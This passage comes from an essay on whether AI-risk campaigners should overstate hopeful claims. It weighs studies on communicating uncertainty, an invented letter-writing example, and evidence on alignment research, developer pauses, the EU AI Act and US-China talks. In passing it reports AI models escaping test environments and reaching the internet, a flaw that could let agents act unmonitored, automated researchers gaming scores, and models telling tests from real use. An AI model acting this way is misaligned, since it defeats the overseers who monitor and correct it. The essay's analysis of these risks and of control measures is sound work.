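Collective action gives the defender a better reply, since some groups succeed only if their members expect to. In an invented example with 10,000 readers, 1,000 will write to their legislators whatever anyone else does, another 3,000 will write only if they expect at least 3,000 letters in total, and the rest will never write. The law needs 3,500 letters to pass. If everyone expects 1,000 letters, only the first group will write and the law will fail, but if everyone expects 4,000, both groups will write and it will pass.

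A speaker who announces that 4,000 people will write can therefore make it true. But if she expects her readers to believe her, she also expects 4,000 people to write, so she no longer doubts the claim. If she expects them not to believe her, the claim is unsupported and useless. If she is unsure, she can say she thinks 4,000 of them will write if they can count on one another. A public pledge, like the one for the march in Washington, lets readers check whether they can count on one another.

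As with James's train passengers, the argument applies only to passing the law. It does not support the promise that the law will then keep AI under control.

### Bad actions that lead to better ones

A first action may matter less for what it achieves than for what it leads to. Someone who writes a pointless letter might then join a group, meet people who know more, and end up working on something useful. Sandman and Valenti's petition collectors saw a small version of this when passers-by became more willing to read a leaflet after signing.

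A campaigner who thinks so needs people to start, and she can get them to do so by giving them instructions and a modest reason to follow them. The confident promise may even get in the way, because a person who believes that one law will settle the matter has no reason to look for a better idea. When the law disappoints him, he may leave, as some supporters of the nuclear freeze did. She can tell him to expect a next step by saying, "Start with this letter, because we are going to need a lot more than one law."

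Another problem with the reply is that people have limited time, and a first action can use it up, as may have happened with tree planting in the 63-country climate study. A campaigner who counts on bad actions leading to better ones should have some evidence that her volunteers go on to take the better ones.

### How candour affects persuasion and trust

The campaigner's case would still be fairly strong if modest claims persuaded nobody and nobody held an exaggeration against a speaker. Much of the evidence on both points comes from research on official statistics and from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to recommend new vaccines on incomplete data.

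In an experiment reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The sentence substantially lowered trust in the number (d = 0.75) and somewhat lowered trust in the people who wrote the report (d = 0.28). The range had no significant effect on either. In a second experiment, neither way of stating the uncertainty lowered trust in the source.

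This suggests that a speaker who admits doubt should state it in numbers. She may lose less trust by saying "I think this law would cut the risk by somewhere between a tenth and a third" than by saying "this law might help, but nobody can be sure". The finding may not fully apply here, because the statistics were about the present, and a range around an unemployment figure is much narrower than an honest range around the effect of an AI law. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, also cites research reviews which found that people react worst when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts, as much of the uncertainty about AI does.

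Admitting uncertainty can also lower compliance. Stedtnitz and her co-authors describe an experiment by Kelp and colleagues (2022) in which a message that stressed uncertainty made people less willing to take a COVID-19 vaccine, especially if they were already reluctant. The confident message gave very high figures, including 100 per cent effectiveness against severe cases, while the uncertain one gave no figures and said, for example, that "most" vaccinated people did not get infected. The vagueness may have lowered willingness as much as the uncertainty did, but a campaigner could fairly cite this result, since "this law would make a disaster less likely" is vague in the same way. Morton and colleagues (2011) found that people were less willing to act on climate change when they saw the probability of extreme weather as a range instead of a single figure. Other researchers found no effect,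 and Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) found that people took precautions more sensibly when they learned how uncertain a weather forecast was.

Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes one of the largest studies of the trade-off, a set of preregistered experiments by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Participants read about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks, such as lower effectiveness than a flu vaccine, made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance, such as calling the vaccine "sufficiently effective", did not raise acceptance. It also lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

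Petersen's group argues that the trust is worth having because health authorities will need it for the next vaccine or the next crisis. Their experiments show the trust, but not how it affects what people do later. The campaigner's promise is also more definite than "sufficiently effective", so she might gain acceptance where vague reassurance gained none. Still, the results make it hard for her to claim either that candour has no drawbacks or that reassurance reliably works.

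### What happens when a hopeful number turns out too high

Stedtnitz and colleagues looked at what people do after a correction. In December 2020 they surveyed 2,165 people in Britain about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. In one part of the experiment, everyone read that the manufacturer's best estimate was that the vaccine would be 90 per cent effective. Some also read that the true figure was very likely between 83 and 97 per cent, and some of those read why nobody could be more exact. Later in the survey, participants learned that the figure was 83 per cent after a few months of use.

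At first, adding the range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. After the correction, people who had seen the range were more willing than those who had seen only the 90 per cent figure, by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 6, or by 0.21 points if they had also read the explanation. The group that saw the range without the explanation had started 0.16 points ahead, possibly by chance, so only part of its 0.28-point lead is due to the correction. Its willingness fell by 0.12 points less than that of people who had seen only the 90 per cent figure, and willingness in the group with the explanation fell by 0.20 points less.

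The range seems to have worked by preparing people for bad news. Of those who had seen only the single figure, 80 per cent said the vaccine had turned out a little less effective than they expected, compared with 59 per cent of those who had seen the range. In another part of the experiment, the estimated rate of serious side effects rose from 2 to 6 in 10,000. People who had seen a range again seemed more willing after the correction, but the difference could have been due to chance.

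This is evidence that campaigners lose some support when events contradict an over-optimistic claim, and that more careful speakers lose less. The loss was small, but it followed an honest mistake of seven percentage points, and readers would probably be less forgiving of a speaker who never believed her own figure. The experiment doesn't show whether exaggeration persuades more people to begin with, because everyone read the same figure of 90 per cent.

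Early official advice about masks is the pandemic's best-known case of suspected noble lying. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying masks, saying they did not protect the general public and health workers needed them. In early April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. That June Anthony Fauci, a government adviser, said officials had been worried about a shortage for health workers, and critics took this as an admission of lying.

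The officials may have been sincere. The evidence that masks protected the public was thin in February, and it took time to realise how often people without symptoms spread the virus. If the officials did lie, they understated a remedy, whereas the campaigner wants to overstate one. So much else changed in those months that nobody can say how much the reversal alone reduced trust. But readers who suspect a lie may stop listening even without proof, and the two halves of Adams's message invited suspicion, since people wondered why health workers needed masks if masks didn't work.

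*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 61 per cent said key information was missing, including information about harms and uncertainties, and about 91 per cent said the communication was hard to understand. Hesitant people have a motive to blame the authorities, so the figures are weak evidence that the communication caused their scepticism. Still, the damage from poor communication may spread to vaccines that officials had described accurately.

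Persuasive writing seems to lose the most trust among the people a campaigner most needs to win over. The Communication Initiative summarises research published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2022, in which readers tended to see balanced messages as more trustworthy than persuasive ones. People who began with negative or neutral views resisted the balanced messages less. Those who already agree with the campaigner may not mind if she exaggerates.

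Speakers shouldn't exaggerate doubt either. In 2025 the CDC changed its public information on vaccines and autism. The earlier version clearly stated that there is no link, and the new one stressed that nobody could rule a link out. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) compared the two versions in an experiment on nearly 3,000 Americans. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that the new version made people see vaccines as riskier, trust the agency less and feel less willing to be vaccinated. The evidence that vaccines don't cause autism is strong, so the new version exaggerated the doubt. A pessimist about AI makes a similar mistake if she calls every law hopeless when she thinks some would help.

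### An example with 10,000 readers

Whether an exaggeration helps the speaker depends on how these effects add up and on what the speaker would have said otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the campaigner writes to 10,000 readers. Every version of her message describes the threat and explains how to write to a legislator. If she adds nothing about the law, 200 readers write. If she adds the modest true claim that the law would make a disaster less likely, 300 write. If she exaggerates and says the law will keep AI under control, 330 write.

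One unit is the good that one letter does, by her own estimate of the law's effectiveness. Readers have a 20 per cent chance of discovering that she never believed the promise. If they do, her next campaign, for an equally useful law, gets 200 fewer letters. The expected loss is therefore 0.2 × 200 = 40 units.

| What she says about the law | Letters | Expected cost of discovery | Net good |
|---|---|---|---|
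| Nothing | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Modest true claim | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Overstated claim | 330 | 40 | 290 |

The overstated claim does less good than the modest claim the campaigner could have made. She credits 130 letters to the exaggeration, but the modest claim would have brought in 100 of them, and the other 30 don't make up for the harm done by discovery. Compared with the warning alone, the overstated claim does 90 more units of good, even after subtracting that harm. Most defences of exaggeration make this second comparison because the experiments on efficacy mostly compare a statement with no statement.

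Judged only by consequences, exaggeration can do more good than the modest claim if discovery is less likely. At 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 20 units, and the overstated claim does 310 units of good, ten more than the modest one. At 15 per cent the two do equal good, because the 30 extra letters balance an expected loss of 30. The overstated claim can also do more good if the modest claim persuades fewer people than the example assumes. If the modest claim produces 280 letters instead of 300, the overstated claim is ahead even when the chance of discovery is 20 per cent.

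The law's effectiveness also matters. If each letter for this law does only half as much good as a letter for the next one, the 30 extra letters are worth 15 units, and the expected loss is still 40. If the law is useless, the extra letters are worth nothing, the modest claim is false too, and she would have to find another law to recommend.

A campaigner who exaggerated would be deceiving people for a gain that she could not reliably detect in her own results. Under the earlier bell-curve conversion, the 100 letters that the modest claim adds correspond to an effect of about 0.17, the same as Bigsby and Albarracín's figure for response efficacy. The 30 letters that the exaggeration adds correspond to an effect of about 0.04. A researcher would need about 53,000 readers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, and the campaigner has 10,000 altogether.

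She can't easily estimate the chance of discovery either. Private doubts come out through old emails, former colleagues and old online forecasts. The promise can also fail without anyone learning what she thought. An AI system escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026. If that happened again a year after the law passed, her readers would remember that she had told them the law would keep AI under control.

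Other people's exaggerations add to the risk. Suppose twenty campaigners each face a 5 per cent chance of discovery, and each decides to exaggerate because they expect to gain 30 units and lose 10. If the chances are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that readers catch at least one campaigner, and they may then stop trusting the rest. If each campaigner suffers this second loss only once, however many of the others are caught, and it comes to more than about 32 units, all twenty would have done better to make the modest claim, including any who were never found out.

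## Which hopeful claims about AI risk have support?

In step 4 of her argument, the campaigner claims that no hopeful claim she believes would work as well as one she doubts. Nobody has measured that, but we can check which hopeful claims she could truthfully make. In late 2026, a hopeful speaker might say that technical work can make advanced AI safe, that developers will stop when danger appears, that law can constrain them, or that governments can coordinate.

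Measures of all four kinds are easy to find, but evidence that they make a catastrophe less likely is much harder to find. To make one less likely, a measure has to prevent a failure that would otherwise have ended in catastrophe. Nobody can observe this directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened. The available evidence shows whether a measure fixed smaller failures, and people disagree about how closely those resemble a catastrophic one.

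| Overstated version | Version the evidence supports | What an optimist could sincerely add | What a pessimist could sincerely add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research will make advanced AI safe. | Researchers can reduce many faults that they know how to measure. | The same methods will probably work on the faults that matter most. | I expect the fatal fault to be one that nobody can measure. |
| Developers will stop when danger appears. | OpenAI has twice paused training after its models escaped. | Companies that have paid to stop once will do it again. | They will restart before they know it is safe. |
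| Law will keep AI under control. | A law can make developers test their systems, report incidents and admit inspectors, if a government enforces it. | Good enforcement would make the danger small. | Inspectors would catch some failures and miss others. |
| Governments will act together in time. | The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for incidents. | These talks could lead to a treaty. | A treaty would help, but I don't expect one in time. |

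### Research on faults that researchers can measure

Some of the best recent news for optimists comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked as an automated researcher, trying to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five copies worked in parallel on each fault. Each copy proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

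The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a training method raises a model's score on an honesty test from 60 to 90 out of 100, it has closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75 per cent of the gap. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

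Anthropic tells general readers that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the automated researchers because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 people in the study had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score.

In a test closer to a company's real work, Chen and his co-authors also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten faults. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

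A speaker can fairly cite this study as evidence that research reduces harmful behaviour, but not that it will prevent a catastrophe. An automated researcher needs a test to improve on, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults may not have one. They did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog presents the same study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title is a better model for a careful speaker because it leaves out "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

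Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the harder research could go wrong without anyone noticing. Much of it depends on judgement, with no score to show whether the answer is right. If people miss mistakes that automated researchers make there, a company could become confident that its next system is safe when it isn't. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises several reasons to expect such mistakes. One is that the mistakes that remain under optimisation pressure are mostly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the study of the ten faults offers a small example. A monitor flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged model to get a better score by chance.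 None of these became a method that the study reported, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

Test scores have another weakness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get a good score and still be dangerous.

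### What OpenAI did when its models escaped

The claim that developers will stop has better support than it did a year ago. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

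In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, weaknesses in the software allowed agents to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

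These decisions show that a developer can stop and that stopping can be useful, since OpenAI found and fixed real weaknesses. But a pause guarantees little. A model escaped in September even though OpenAI had spent part of the summer strengthening its research environments. Both pauses came after an escape, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system on 22 October. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

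OpenAI's conduct is also weak evidence about other companies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company might still pause, but a speaker can no longer cite that pledge.

A developer's decision to stop can prevent a catastrophe only if four things happen: a warning sign appears before the harm is irreversible, the developer notices it, the developer stops for long enough to fix the problem, and its rivals do not go ahead and cause the same disaster. If each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can be fairly confident about every step and still be wrong to say that developers will stop in time. OpenAI's pauses are evidence mainly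 about whether developers notice warning signs and stop for long enough.

### What a law can require

Governments can use the law to constrain AI developers, by ordering them to do things and punishing them if they refuse. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to know whether these powers make anyone safer.

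The United States has relied more on promises. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump told CBS News in November, "I don't mind guardrails", but did not want them to put America behind. A speaker could quote this as evidence that a law is possible, but calling one likely would be an overstatement.

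The campaigner's law would bar companies from releasing their most powerful systems until independent inspectors judge them safe. But it would not cover a system that escapes during testing, as the model in the Hugging Face incident did. OpenAI itself says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. If the campaigner agrees, she should ask for a law that covers training and testing, and she has a reason to doubt her old promise apart from general pessimism.

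Inspectors also need a way to tell whether a system is safe, so confidence in the law requires a fair amount of optimism about the science. If the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe are common, inspectors could unknowingly approve a dangerous system. A law that halted the training of more powerful systems would avoid this problem, because officials would only have to detect the training, not judge whether the resulting system is safe. This is one reason someone with MIRI's forecast might prefer a ban to inspections.

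Inspectors could still do useful work without being able to certify that a system is safe. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood found flaws. A law could give inspectors the right to carry out such reviews at every large developer and to check the repairs afterwards. It could also require the monitoring that OpenAI now applies to its most capable models. If OpenAI's staff receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing being monitored, which rivals might be unwilling to pay unless everyone had to.

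Such a law would probably prevent some escapes. How much it would lower the chance of extinction depends on whether extinction would start with an escape that inspectors could catch, and the optimist and the pessimist still have different forecasts about that.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed to a further exchange in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology.

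An incident channel between the US and China could prevent some disasters. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives an example from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, in which AI agents from one country get into sensitive infrastructure in the other. Without a quick way to talk, the first country could not easily assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The channel might therefore stop an accident from becoming a war, but it would not by itself bring the agents back under control. Its value also depends on details the two sides still had to settle before they met in November, such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

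After the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Saying that "the superpowers have agreed to keep AI under human control" would stretch a reported understanding about military operations to cover every AI system.

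There is strong evidence against promising that a treaty to halt or limit AI development will come soon. Trump told reporters in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told journalists before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

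This counts against collective efficacy, the claim that people can get governments to sign a treaty, but not against the claim that a treaty would work if governments signed and enforced it. Political positions can change, and in the past year the two governments have gone from agreeing to talk to agreeing on a channel. A speaker can honestly call that progress if she also mentions that the American president rejects the next step.

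### The same claim from two speakers

Two researchers could read all of this evidence and still disagree about whether technical work will make advanced AI safe, with one putting the chance at 90 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. Only the first could sincerely tell an audience that research will probably solve the problem, so whether the claim is supported depends on which of them makes it.

The second researcher can still mention the first one's confidence by saying, "Some people who have worked on this for years are confident that we'll solve it, and I'm not." This is true, and it gives the audience a reason for hope that he doesn't share. But he can't honestly quote only his confident colleague, because listeners would assume he agreed with her, and he would be using her sincerity to hide his doubts.

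An optimist can be sincere and still be wrong or careless. Someone who promises that companies will stop in time, without checking what happened when they did stop, isn't lying, but her listeners would be unwise to rely on her. Developers deserve some extra suspicion because they profit if the public believes their safeguards work. A pessimist who says that nothing has reduced any of the risks is careless too, because she ignores the ten faults and the flaws that OpenAI repaired.

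### A pessimist's warning, rewritten

Suppose the campaigner thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will kill most people on Earth. She thinks a law with independent inspectors would lower that to 88 per cent, because they would catch some failures early. The numbers are invented, but the forecast is about as bleak as it can be while leaving her something to recommend. Instead of promising that the law will keep AI under control, she could say this:

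> Companies are building AI systems more capable than any person. I think they will probably lose control of one, and that it will kill most people on Earth, including you and your family. This summer an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked outside systems. In October, outside reviewers reported a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affect its main safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified that. I'm asking you to write to your representative this week in support of a law that would let independent inspectors examine these systems during training, check the repairs, and stop the work if they find something dangerous. Inspectors have already found flaws like this one, so I think this law would make a disaster less likely. I don't think it would be enough, and we will need to ask for more.

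The speaker's response efficacy statement is that the law would make a disaster less likely, and she believes it. She also gives a reason for it, which she never did for her old promise. She does not claim that enough people will write or that lawmakers will listen.

Some readers could take "less likely" to mean a large improvement. If someone asks, she should say that she means about two percentage points. Two per cent of eight billion people is 160 million, so by her estimate the law would save that many lives on average if it passed. That is a hopeful claim, and she can make it too.

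A pessimist who thinks inspections would only reassure the public while companies carried on couldn't use this script, because she would be recommending something she considers harmful. She would have to ask for a ban or a treaty, and could say, "A worldwide halt would remove this danger for as long as it held. I doubt that governments will agree to one, and I'm asking you to help prove me wrong." She makes a stronger claim than the campaigner about how well her remedy would work, but is much less confident of getting it.

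### What the pessimist can't truthfully offer

The campaigner can't offer a reader anything that protects him the way a tetanus vaccine does. By her own forecast, he still faces an 88 per cent chance of catastrophe even if he writes the letter, persuades his friends to write and the law passes. She can't tell him that his children will be safe or that his letter will make the difference. She also can't say that the experts have the problem under control, because she doesn't think they do.

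These may be the things he most wants to hear. The rewritten warning describes an enormous threat and a remedy that the speaker calls insufficient, so according to the EPPM it may push some readers into fear control. Her old promise might have kept them listening because it described a remedy as big as the danger.

She could make the warning easier to bear by leaving out how likely she thinks the catastrophe is, but many readers would then think she is more hopeful than she is, even if every remaining sentence were true. She could also spend less time on death and more on the flaws that inspectors have found. That would help some readers without misleading anyone, as long as she still gave the same forecast. If a reader will write a letter only if he is promised that the law will keep his family safe, she can't get that letter without lying to him.
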